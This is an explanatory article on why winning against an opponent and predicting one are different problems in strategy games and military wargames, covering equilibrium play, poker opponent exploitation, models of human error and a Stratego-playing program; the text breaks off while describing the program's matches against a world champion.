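# Machine and human play in strategy games and wargames, and the limits of modelling human adversaries

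## Games, wargames and what it means to model an opponent

A strategy game has fixed rules and a defined winner. Examples include chess, Go, poker and StarCraft II, a computer game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. Computer programs now beat the best human players at many of these games, but a program that beats a champion can be bad at predicting a beginner's next move. The program searches for the move most likely to win, while a beginner often plays a different one because she overlooks a threat to her queen or follows an opening she half remembers. Knowing the best move does little to predict which of thirty inferior moves she will pick.

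The gap matters outside games because armed forces train officers and test plans in simulated conflicts, or wargames, and some want machines to take part. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory commissioned *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) to find out how far the techniques behind the game-playing programs would carry over to wargames. An enemy commander may be inexperienced, follow an unfamiliar doctrine, or not be trying to win the battle.

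### Terms for games and players

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Poker between two people is zero-sum if the house takes no cut. A game has imperfect information when players cannot see everything that matters. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts Go, where both players see every stone, with Texas hold'em poker, where each player holds private cards and has to reason about odds and bluffs.

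In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself, often including earlier versions. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a computer game between two teams of five, played 80 per cent of its training games against its current self and the rest against an older version, according to Goodman and colleagues. Self-play supplies as many opponents as the computers can run, but they all play more or less like the program itself.

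An equilibrium strategy is a strategy from a set in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Write u_i for player i's payoff, s*_i for that player's strategy in the set, and s*_−i for the strategies of everyone else. The set is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy s_i,

u_i(s*_i, s*_−i) ≥ u_i(s_i, s*_−i).

The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose among the three throws at random, with equal probability. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a particular way of playing. Against a child who always throws rock, the best response is paper, which wins every round, while the equilibrium strategy breaks even on average.

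An Elo rating is a number for playing strength that yields an expected score between any two players. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, player A's expected score against player B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A chess player rated 200 points above her opponent should score about 0.76 points a game. The formula places all players on a single line from weak to strong, and some games do not fit on a line. Zhang and colleagues call a game non-transitive if strategy A can beat B, and B can beat C, while A fails to beat C. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual example, and no single number per player can represent such a cycle. A rating also leaves out how a player loses. Two beginners with the same rating may have quite different blind spots.

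An opponent model is a prediction of what a particular opponent, or kind of opponent, will do in each situation. For example, a poker player who has noticed that an opponent folds to large bets two times in three has a simple model of that opponent.

### How a wargame differs from a board or computer game

A wargame is a simulated conflict whose course depends on the decisions of players on opposing sides. Rules or umpires determine the outcomes of those decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) acknowledges that no definition is generally accepted, and it does not use NATO's because that definition omits the players' decisions. In *Defense Analysis* (2023), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) distinguishes wargames from military exercises, which move real troops and equipment, and from modelling and simulation, which mostly produce numbers.

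The rules of chess determine the result of every legal move, but a wargame player may order something that the designer never considered and the rules don't cover. Somebody then has to decide what happens. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) describes the usual procedure from inside the US Naval War College. Opposing teams write orders, and a group of experts debates the outcome, using the best data they have, their professional judgement and sometimes dice.

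Umpires therefore shape the result, but it is hard to measure by how much, because a human umpire asked to repeat a ruling may remember the first one. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested repeat rulings with AI models as umpires instead. The models ruled twice on 378 player actions from nine games of a scripted exercise, with every die roll held fixed. Between the two runs, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed when a model could only adjust a target number taken from the rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent changed when it set the target alone. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and human umpires may be more or less consistent than the models. But the result fits an older complaint by the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, whom Epstein cites, that the umpire is more the "dominant player" than a neutral controller.

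Some practitioners would give umpires less discretion. Ellison and Shepherd (2024), in *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where “Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better”?*, argue that a serious wargame needs explicit rules, fixed before the players make any decisions, because otherwise the outcome depends on chance or the umpires' whim and players have no basis for a careful decision. This is a standard for designers to aim for, but a game that allows real invention will sometimes fall short of it.

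Objectives are also less fixed in wargames. Goodman and colleagues compared wargames with chess, Go, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and several other test environments on 14 features. StarCraft II and Dota 2 were closer to wargames than chess was, partly because both hide enemy units that are out of sight, but none of the comparison games varied the players' objectives much. In a wargame, a commander trying to take a strategic location may receive orders halfway through to fall back and reinforce another front. The two sides usually start with different forces and objectives. Designers often reduce these objectives to victory points, and if they weight the points badly, a machine player behaves implausibly. Unequal sides also make self-play less useful, because a policy learned for the Blue side is a poor guide to what a differently equipped Red side will do.

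Programs also play far more games than people do in wargames. In 14 days of training, each agent of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, went through up to 200 years of play. Goodman and colleagues put the usual number of runs with human players in the low single figures. Wargames are hard to repeat because they take a long time to plan and can involve many people. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) says a full-scale wargame takes from months to a year or longer to plan, and a US Navy logistics game that the GAO observed in May 2022 had over 200 participants from more than 40 organisations. With so few runs, luck can strongly affect the results. Suppose that in one game out of twenty a patrol spots a camouflaged tank column early, and this decides the battle. If that happens in the only game played, the result is poor evidence of how good the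 plan was, so umpires sometimes record such an event, wind the game back and continue as though it had not occurred.

Organisers seldom run a wargame to find out who wins. In 2023 Seapower's *Shall we play a game* quoted Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at the research organisation CNA, as saying, "Winning is the wrong way to look at wargaming." In 1905, for example, Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game only 22 vessels were in operation by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. Germany won, but the game was useful because it exposed the shipping problem, which led to new mobilisation plans. A UK Ministry of Defence handbook credits those plans with helping to defeat the German offensive of 1914, but that is a large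 claim, and the handbook was written to revive wargaming.

Wargame players may forget that a real conflict would continue after the game's last turn. They may stake everything on that turn and leave their forces exposed to a counter-attack that would come after the game ends. Goodman and colleagues call this playing the game instead of the problem, and think machine players are especially prone to it unless their designers specify the reward carefully.

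### Rigid computer wargames and open-ended seminar games

Wargames differ from one another as much as they differ from chess. In a rigid wargame, players choose among set kinds of move and the rules determine the consequences. One example is Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations, a commercial simulation that computes the results of air and sea combat. In a seminar game, players sit around a table and describe what they would do, and a moderator decides what happens next. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) counts anything possible in real life as a valid answer in such a game. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had both kinds in the 1950s, when its mathematicians and its social scientists built rival versions of a Cold War game. Many games fall between the two. Under the semi-rigid method in the US Naval War College's handbook,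 for instance, the rules produce a result and the lead umpire may overrule it.

Practitioners disagree about which kind of wargame suits analysis. The *Wargaming Handbook* from CICDE, the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, recommends rigid rules and algorithms for testing a concept or doctrine, and loose discussion games for practising decisions and teamwork. Compton and colleagues are wary of using algorithms as umpires even in analytical games. They argue that data on future wars are incomplete, so a computed result can look more exact than it is, and that players start trying to beat the program instead of thinking about the enemy.

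A machine can learn a rigid wargame much as it learned StarCraft II, by playing a great many games in a fast simulator. For a long time, seminar games could not be learned this way. In 2020, Goodman and colleagues concentrated on games that a computer moderates. Since then, language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer in text, have become able to act as players in seminar games. Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe, a system in which language models can fill every seat, including the moderator's. A tabletop exercise that takes a small group of people twenty minutes or more ran in under a minute. Seminar games can therefore be repeated many more times, but a thousand runs show the spread of one model's behaviour, which may or may not resemble the spread among people.

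### Three questions about a machine player

Claims about machines in games and wargames often conflate three questions: whether the machine can win, whether it can predict its opponent, and whether it can stand in for a human player.

Match results measure how well a machine wins, and an Elo rating summarises them in one number. They require a game with an agreed winner and enough games to average out luck, which strategy games provide but seminar games do not. To test whether a machine can predict its opponent, a researcher has to show it situations that people actually faced, ask it what those people did, and count the correct answers. A machine that wins more games will not necessarily do better on this test, and a program that reproduced a beginner's moves perfectly would score highly on it while playing only as well as the beginner.

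A machine can stand in for a human player if a game with the machine playing one side leads to the decisions and lessons that a game among people would have produced. It could do this without predicting any individual, if its choices varied as widely as people's do and for similar reasons. It could also fail by playing too well, if it never made the subjective and sometimes irrational decisions that the wargame's sponsor wanted to study. The US Army's Center for Army Analysis values wargames because they bring out the parts of a problem that depend on such decisions, according to the GAO's summary of its guidance.

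Ellison and Shepherd conclude that AI can support human players but never replace them. They limit this argument to games meant to train people or to learn how people decide, and it holds for those games. It is weaker for the procurement games that Goodman and colleagues describe, in which analysts repeat a tightly controlled scenario to compare two pieces of equipment. A consistent machine player might be an advantage in procurement games, provided it uses the equipment roughly as soldiers would.

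Of the three questions, researchers have the strongest evidence on whether machines can win, at least where the rules are fixed. How well a machine predicts moves depends heavily on whose moves they are and what data it learned from. The evidence on whether machines can stand in for people is thinner and more mixed.

### Three senses of "weak"

Calling an opponent "weak" causes similar confusion. In the ordinary sense, a weak player has low skill and often chooses moves that a strong player would reject. A chess beginner who leaves a piece undefended wants to keep it but hasn't seen the danger. To predict her moves, a model has to represent what she overlooks and how often.

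Other players look weak because they do not know, or do not follow, the conventions of the game. An able newcomer to Go may ignore the standard corner sequences and make moves that no trained player would, some of which may turn out to be good. Military convention can mislead experts in the same way. Admiral Chester Nimitz told the Naval War College in 1950 that its games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks, as the UK Ministry of Defence and Compton and colleagues both recount. The American players had not imagined that an opponent would use suicide pilots, but Japan's use of them was not a sign of low skill.

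A player may also have aims other than winning. A father playing chess with his daughter gives up a rook to keep the game interesting. A commander abandons a town he could have held because he needs the troops next month or his government wants a ceasefire. If the machine scores moves only by how much they help win the game or battle, it will count both as errors. To predict these players, it would need a different account of what they are trying to achieve, which more examples of blunders would not provide.

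One move seldom shows why a player made it. A frightened novice, an officer from another tradition and a veteran ordered to save his force might all withdraw from a defensible position. They would probably act differently afterwards, and a low Elo rating would not distinguish them because it is based only on results.

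## Why beating an opponent and predicting one are different problems

In some games, a program can avoid losing without knowing anything about its opponent. Predicting that opponent takes a different kind of knowledge, which does not always help the program win.

### The minimax guarantee

John von Neumann proved the central result, the minimax theorem, in 1928. It applies to two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of moves. Write u_1(σ_1, σ_2) for player 1's average payoff when she uses strategy σ_1 and her opponent uses σ_2. If both may choose at random among their moves, then

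max_σ1 min_σ2 u_1(σ_1, σ_2) = min_σ2 max_σ1 u_1(σ_1, σ_2) = v_1.

The left side is the most she can guarantee herself if she commits to a strategy first and her opponent then chooses the response that is worst for her. The middle is what she gets if he has to commit first. By the theorem, the two are equal, and this shared amount, v_1, is the value of the game to her.

An equilibrium strategy guarantees her an average payoff of at least v_1 whatever the opponent does. At equilibrium he cannot gain by changing his strategy, and in a zero-sum game that means he cannot lower her payoff. This holds whether he is a champion, a beginner or a player who moves at random, so she needs no model of him. A program can work out the strategy from the rules alone, without seeing any human games.

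The guarantee covers averages, so she can still lose a match through a bad run of cards. In a game that favours neither side, v_1 is zero, so the strategy guarantees only that she will not lose in the long run.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls below this floor against the opponent best suited to beat it:

ex(σ_1) = max_σ2 [v_1 − u_1(σ_1, σ_2)].

An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, but it may forfeit winnings against a flawed opponent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), a paper on poker programs, defines the most it can forfeit against a fixed, flawed opponent as the difference between what a best response would earn and the value of the game.

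### A worked example in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and an opponent throws rock 50 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 25 per cent each. A player who always throws paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, so she averages +0.25 a round. A player who picks each throw at random with equal probability averages 0 against any opponent.

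Now suppose she has misread him, and he actually throws scissors half the time. If she always throws paper, she wins a quarter of the rounds and loses half, for an average of −0.25 a round. If he notices and throws only scissors, she loses every round.

It is easy to misread an opponent from only a few rounds. A player who chooses at random among the three options will choose one of them at least five times in ten rounds in about 63 per cent of cases. Anyone who treats a 50 per cent share in ten rounds as proof of a habit will wrongly see habits in most players who choose at random.

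Even in rock-paper-scissors, a player can beat an opponent without predicting him reliably. The best guess about the rock-heavy opponent's next throw is wrong half the time, yet paper still wins more often than it loses against him. Knowing a player's exact strategy gives no advantage if he chooses each throw at random with equal probability. In chess, someone who picks legal moves at random is about as hard to predict as a player can be, and any competent program will beat him.

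### Why equilibrium play makes money in poker

In rock-paper-scissors, mixing the three throws equally never profits on average, because no throw is a mistake against it. In poker, players can make many outright mistakes, such as folding an unbeatable hand, and an equilibrium player profits from these without having noticed any tendency in the opponent. But an equilibrium player doesn't always profit when an opponent bluffs far too often. He may call just often enough that bluffing and folding are worth the same to the opponent, who then loses no more on average by bluffing too much.

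Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured the difference in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Their near-equilibrium program beat A60, a weak program left over from a failed experiment, by 93 millibets (thousandths of the smaller bet) a hand. A strategy computed specifically to beat A60 won 2,170 a hand. (A player who folds every hand loses 750.) The near-equilibrium program profited from A60's mistakes, but won only about 4 per cent as much as the tailored strategy.

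The tailored strategies did badly against opponents other than their targets. The researchers built one for each of seven programs, and all of them lost to A60 except the one built for it. That one lost to every other program it played, by between 305 and 701 millibets a hand. Building each model also typically required five million hands of the target's play, and no enemy commander will supply a comparable record.

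### Exploiting an opponent at limited risk

Johanson and colleagues wanted a strategy that would use a model of the opponent without depending on it completely. Their example is a new version of a familiar program, which might play 75 per cent of hands as the old one did and the rest in some unknown way. They modify the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play anything, including whatever hurts the player most. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as two copies of the game joined by a chance event whose outcome only the opponent sees. The player's equilibrium strategy in the modified game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1.

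For the same rock-heavy opponent, with p = 0.75, the restricted response is to throw paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third and scissors never. Against the modelled opponent it earns about 0.167 a round, two-thirds of what always throwing paper earns. The most that any opponent can take from it is 0.333 a round, compared with 1 for always throwing paper. The rock throws limit the loss because they beat the scissors that an opponent would use against paper, and they break even against the rock-heavy player. A cruder compromise, throwing paper in two-thirds of rounds and choosing equally among all three throws in the rest, earns the same 0.167, but an opponent can take up to 0.667 a round from it.

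Johanson and colleagues proved that, for any p above zero, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the restricted response. Such a strategy would also do better in the modified game, which is impossible because the restricted response is already a best response there.

In their poker tests, they chose p so that each restricted response was exploitable for about 100 millibets a hand. The table gives average winnings in millibets a hand for five of the seven target programs. The last two columns show how each counter-strategy did across all eight programs in the tournament.

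| Target program | Near-equilibrium program against target | Best response against target | Restricted response against target | Best response, average against all eight | Restricted response, average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
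| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | 2 | 54 |

The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 across the same eight. A player who did not know which program she faced would therefore have gained little by sticking to one restricted response, and with some choices would have lost a little. Most of the benefit came from having the right model. The researchers addressed this by having an algorithm switch among four restricted responses according to how well each was doing. In matches of 1,000 hands against two programs that the researchers had not used to build this combination, it won more than the near-equilibrium program did.

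Safe opponent exploitation is a stricter standard. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe it as profiting from an opponent's errors while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) is the standard treatment. In a game played many times, a player can risk as much as the opponent's mistakes have already given her in expectation. If they have given her an expected profit of 5 chips above the value, she can risk up to 5 chips on a guess about his habits and still keep the guarantee. Chips won through lucky cards do not count, because they did not come from his mistakes. Safe exploitation is impossible in rock-paper-scissors, because choosing each move with equal probability earns an average of 0 against everyone, so the opponent's mistakes never give her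 anything to risk.

To keep such a budget, a player needs to know the value of the game and an equilibrium strategy for it. Jeary and Turrini point out that this limits the method to small games, because programs for no-limit Texas hold'em can only approximate an equilibrium. They instead measure safety relative to the worst result that the program's own approximate strategy could suffer, which gives a weaker guarantee but one that a real program can meet.

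An opponent can also set a trap by showing a weakness until the machine relies on it, then changing his play. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that exploiting methods are often vulnerable both to such deception and to unintended modelling errors. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) prefer to assign probabilities to a range of possible opponent strategies, because a single best guess is very unlikely to be exactly right.

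Recent programs have improved on the methods of 2007, mostly in small games. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports a poker agent that won more than its baseline against each of a set of deliberately flawed opponents in two miniature forms of poker. In the larger of the two, it nearly broke even against an equilibrium strategy. The agent in *StratFormer* (2026) played a game with 936 information sets, the situations a player can tell apart. Researchers choose games of this size because they can compute exact best responses in them. Full two-player limit hold'em has about 9 × 10^17 states.

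### Quantal response

All of these methods take a model of the opponent as given. One widely used model for people assumes that they choose better options more often, but not always. In a quantal response, the probability of choosing action a is proportional to exp(λU(a)):

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ_b exp(λU(b)).

U(a) is the value of action a to the player, the sum runs over all available actions b, and λ sets how reliably she picks the better ones. She chooses at random when λ = 0 and settles on the best action as λ grows.

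Suppose three moves are worth 1, 0.9 and 0. A stronger player, with λ = 10, chooses them with probabilities of about 73 per cent, 27 per cent and almost zero. A weaker player, with λ = 1, chooses them with probabilities of about 44, 40 and 16 per cent. Someone who knows the formula, the values and λ exactly can do no better than guess the top move every time, which is right 73 per cent of the time for the stronger player and 44 per cent for the weaker one. More data cannot raise either figure, because the remaining variation in the player's choices is random.

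The gap widens when there are more moves to choose from. If one move is worth 1 and twenty-nine others are worth 0, a player with λ = 10 chooses the good move more than 99 per cent of the time, while a player with λ = 1 chooses it about 9 per cent of the time. For both players, the correct model assigns equal probability to the other twenty-nine moves, so it provides no basis for guessing among them.

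If a weak player's mistakes are random, the player is therefore harder to predict than a strong one, even with the correct model. Real mistakes are often more regular. A beginner may open every game with the same four moves, for example, which makes those moves easy to predict. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that modelling mistakes as random noise fits some data on human decisions well, but that people also depart from rationality in systematic ways. If a player keeps making the same mistake, an observer who assumes that all mistakes are random will start to conclude that the player wants the result.

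### Level-k reasoning

Level-k models describe one kind of systematic error, in which players stop too early when thinking about what the other side is thinking. A level-0 player follows a simple habit, a level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best response to level 1, and so on.

A convoy can take a short road or a long one, and an ambusher can watch only one of them. A level-0 convoy commander takes the short road because it is short. A level-1 ambusher expects this and waits there. A level-2 commander expects the ambush and takes the long road. A level-3 ambusher expects that and waits on the long road.

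Deeper reasoning does not always help. The level-3 ambusher misses the level-0 commander's convoy because she has prepared for a cleverer opponent. She would do best to think exactly one step further than he does, so she has to know how far he thinks. She cannot learn this from one trip, because a level-4 commander, who expects the ambush on the long road, takes the short road just as a level-0 commander does.

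An equilibrium ambusher avoids the problem by choosing a road at random each day, with probabilities that depend on what each outcome is worth. As a result, she sometimes misses a commander who always takes the short road and would be easy to catch. In a level-k model, the modeller also has to guess the level-0 habit, and a wrong guess carries through to every level above it.

### More than two players, or partly shared interests

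The minimax guarantee holds because an opponent in a two-player zero-sum game can hurt a player only by helping himself. This is no longer true with a third player. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who is alone in her choice pays 1 to each of the others. If all three toss fair coins, each averages 0 and none can do better by changing only her own strategy, so this is an equilibrium. Now let two of them always choose heads. The third, still playing her equilibrium strategy, is alone half the time, so her average result drops from 0 to −1 a round. No other strategy would protect her from a pair who might settle on either heads or tails.

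Equilibrium strategies can fail even with two players if the players share some interests. Suppose two friendly patrols with no radio want to meet at either the bridge or the mill. Both going to the bridge is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the mill. If each patrol follows a different equilibrium, they miss each other, although each has correctly played its part in the one it chose. By contrast, Johanson and colleagues note that in a two-player zero-sum game, strategies drawn from different equilibria still form an equilibrium with the same value.

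Ganzfried and Sun conclude that equilibrium play has no compelling theoretical justification outside two-player zero-sum games. A player could instead prepare for the worst the others might do, but that means treating potential allies as enemies. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a compromise in which the player assumes that each opponent will, with some chosen probability, act in the most harmful way and will otherwise pursue their own interests. A player who has a model of an opponent can use it in place of the worst case.

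Many conflicts fall outside the guarantee for these reasons. Two states in a nuclear crisis both lose if it escalates, and coalition partners fight the same enemy for different goals. To choose well in such cases, a machine needs some idea of what the others will do. The same is true in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances.

### Separating aims from errors

It might seem that a machine could watch an opponent for long enough to learn both what he wants and how he tends to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can never settle this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores actions and situations by how much she wants them, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her skill and bias. Her policy π, the full list of what she would do in every situation, is then

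π = p(R).

The observer sees the behaviour π and has to infer the planner p and the reward R from it. Any R is consistent with π, because some planner would produce π from that R, if necessary by ignoring it. An officer who gives up a defensible town may have misjudged his chances, be saving his force, or even want to lose the war. If −p is the planner that responds to each reward as p would to its opposite, then (−p, −R) yields the same behaviour as (p, R). For example, a chess player who tries to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who tries to lose but mistakes the best moves for the worst.

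Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and merely follows π. In another, she wants only to do what π prescribes, and does it perfectly. The reversed pair (−p, −R) is hardly longer than the original because it only adds two minus signs.

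They also argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify details such as how strong each bias is and when it applies. They offer this step as a conjecture, and it is the easiest to dispute. A reasonable explanation could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, since the behaviour comes from a complicated brain. Critics can also object that the same reasoning would apply to physics. The history of the universe could be divided into an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that happened next, yet few people think this stops physicists from preferring simple laws. The comparison is imperfect, because a person may not have a single reward function to discover. Neither objection explains how simplicity could be used to distinguish an aim from its opposite.

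A more practical reply is that prediction does not require the split. An observer who knows π can predict every move without knowing why the player makes it, and a program trained to imitate recorded games learns an approximation of π directly. But records cover only some situations. When a commander receives new orders or fights on unfamiliar ground, the observer has to extrapolate from his earlier moves, and the reasons for those moves matter.

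People constantly judge each other's aims and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. They hope that a small set of these, together with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest. This approach is probably the best one for opponent modelling too, but the assumptions may not hold across cultures. They cite research from 1984 in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The American officers who failed to foresee kamikaze attacks had assumed, reasonably by their own standards, that a pilot wants to come home.

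### The size of the effects

These results don't measure how large the effects are between real players. The λ in the quantal response formula must be estimated from data, and its value depends on the units used for payoffs, because doubling every payoff has the same effect on behaviour as doubling λ. An estimate from one game may therefore be meaningless in another. Only experiments can show how much chess players of different ratings differ in predictability.

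The poker results vary just as much with the opponent. A strategy tailored to the opponent won 23 times as much as near-equilibrium play against A60, but only about twice as much against S2298. The opponents were all programs, and some had defects that no human player would share. Exploitability is also a limited guide, because it measures how much a strategy loses to the opponent best able to beat it, and a player may never face that opponent. Davis (2015) cites extensive evidence that exploitability can be poorly correlated with how well strategies do against one another.

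Small advantages are also hard to detect. Johanson and colleagues calculate that a poker player who is 10 millibets a hand better than her opponent would typically need more than a million hands to be 95 per cent sure of finishing ahead.

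## Results of matches between machines and strong human players

How much a match record proves depends on who the opponents were, how many games they played and what the rules allowed each side to do.

### From chess to Dota 2

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. In poker, a game of imperfect information, Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Its successor, Pluribus, then beat professionals in six-player games, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*.

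A short match by itself is weak evidence of which player is stronger. If two Go players were equally strong, each would have about a 19 per cent chance of winning at least four games out of five. Later results showed that machines are stronger than people at chess and Go. The best programs are now far stronger than those of 1997 and 2016, although people have since beaten some leading Go programs by playing in unusual ways. Pluribus played at tables of six, where the minimax guarantee does not apply, so only play could show that its approach worked.

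StarCraft II and Dota 2 run in real time, which makes a fair match harder to arrange. StarCraft players give orders by clicking and typing, and a program without limits could give far more orders than any person and never misplace a click. It could then win battles with a plan no better than its opponent's. DeepMind therefore capped the number of actions its program AlphaStar could take within a few seconds. A cap on the average over a whole game would have been less effective, because a program could stay idle in quiet periods and save its actions for a fight. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of the game's online ladder, in 2019. Even under a cap, a program may aim its clicks better than a person, so AlphaStar's result may partly reflect dexterity as well as judgement.

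In the same year OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, but in a restricted version of the game. Each player controls a character called a hero, normally chosen from more than a hundred with different abilities. OpenAI allowed only a small fraction of them, so the program never had to learn most of the combinations that professionals face, and the champions could not use most of the heroes they had practised with. Human players later beat both AlphaStar and OpenAI Five in some games.

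Restrictions of this kind can remove the hardest part of a game. Clubic cites a bridge program that beat world champions in 2022. The organisers had left out the bidding, in which partners have to tell each other about their cards using a small set of permitted calls.

### Stratego and the problem of hidden pieces

Stratego is a board wargame for two players on a 10-by-10 grid. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in four rows, and the players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal those pieces, and the higher rank usually wins. A player who captures the enemy flag wins the game.

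The pieces in Stratego can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, while a player in Texas hold'em can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards. The strongest poker programs calculate how a player would act with every possible hidden hand. The computation this requires grows with the number of possibilities, so the method is infeasible for Stratego.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that copes with hidden information on this scale. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026. Part of the difficulty, as senior author Gabriele Farina explains in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), is that a player who bluffs more often makes each bluff less valuable, because the opponent comes to expect it. The value of a move in Stratego depends on the position, as it does in chess,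 but also on how often the player would have made the same move with different pieces.

### How Ataraxos learned to play

Ataraxos learned entirely from games against itself. One neural network, the setup network, places the 40 pieces one square at a time. Another, the move network, chooses moves and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Training makes a choice more likely if it led to a better result than the network had predicted, and less likely if it led to a worse one. Researchers call the difference between the actual and predicted results the advantage of the choice.

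When information is hidden, self-play can cycle between strategies without settling on a good one. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that throws rock too often will meet copies of itself that throw paper, then copies that throw scissors, then rock again, and may never learn to play all three equally often. Sokota and colleagues reduce these swings by penalising the networks for becoming too predictable and by limiting how far each round of training can change them. They begin with a strong penalty and large changes, then reduce both. The program remained weak when they reduced the penalty too slowly. Reducing it too fast brought quick improvement at first, but the program then settled into a narrow range of play, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

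This stage took one week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors and produced 163 million finished games. The move network trained only on moves with large positive or negative advantages. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and also made the final program stronger. The researchers have not fully explained the gain in strength.

### How Ataraxos estimates hidden pieces and chooses a move

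The researchers then trained a third network, the belief network, for four days on four H100s. It learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what one player can see in a position, with the correct answers taken from the self-play games. The network predicts the pieces one at a time, basing each prediction on the earlier ones, so that each sample is plausible as a whole army.

The belief network models the opponent as another Ataraxos. It never trained on human games, and people arrange their pieces differently from Ataraxos. To help with this mismatch, the researchers used dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it depends less on the exact examples it has seen.

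Before each move, Ataraxos draws a set of possible enemy armies from the belief network. It tries each candidate move against these armies and plays the game forward, with the move network choosing for both sides. It then averages the network's estimates of the positions reached. In its match against the champion, it used 1,000 simulated continuations, each 40 moves deep, and averaged about 1.26 seconds a move, which is faster than people play.

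Always choosing the move with the highest average would make the program predictable, and would place too much trust in simulations in which both sides play like Ataraxos. The program adjusts its probabilities instead. Let Q(a) be the average result for move a, π(a) the move network's original probability of choosing it, and ρ(a) its probability under a reference policy that moves pieces at random. The new probabilities π′ maximise

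Σ_a π′(a)Q(a) − 0.02 · KL(π′, π) − 0.002 · KL(π′, ρ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term rewards good moves, the second keeps the program close to its trained habits, and the third keeps it slightly random. The solution is

π′(a) ∝ [π(a)^0.02 · ρ(a)^0.002 · exp(Q(a))]^(1/0.022).

Suppose the move network chooses move A 70 per cent of the time and move B 30 per cent, and the reference policy gives both moves the same probability. Suppose also that the simulations estimate B's value as 0.02 higher than A's, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Ataraxos would then choose A about 47 per cent of the time and B about 53 per cent. Without the second term, it would choose B almost every time.

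The researchers measured what each part contributes by switching it off. The move network alone rated 2,095 on their Elo scale. Adding search raised the rating to 2,218, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.67 a game against the version without search. When they removed the term that holds the search close to the move network, the rating fell to 1,733 because the search exploited quirks of the move network that other opponents do not share. The poker strategies that Johanson and colleagues tailored to one opponent failed against others for much the same reason.

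A version of Ataraxos that replaced the belief network with beliefs suited to a purely random opponent was rated 2,148, only 70 points below the full version, and the two ratings' margins of error overlap slightly. Most of Ataraxos's strength therefore seems to come from the way it learned to play, and less from accurately guessing what its opponent is hiding.

### The Stratego matches

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. He played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks in July 2025 on the website Strategus, under its usual time limits. Each player had 15 minutes for the game, and the clock started only after the first three seconds of each move. The researchers paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for a win and $50 for a draw.

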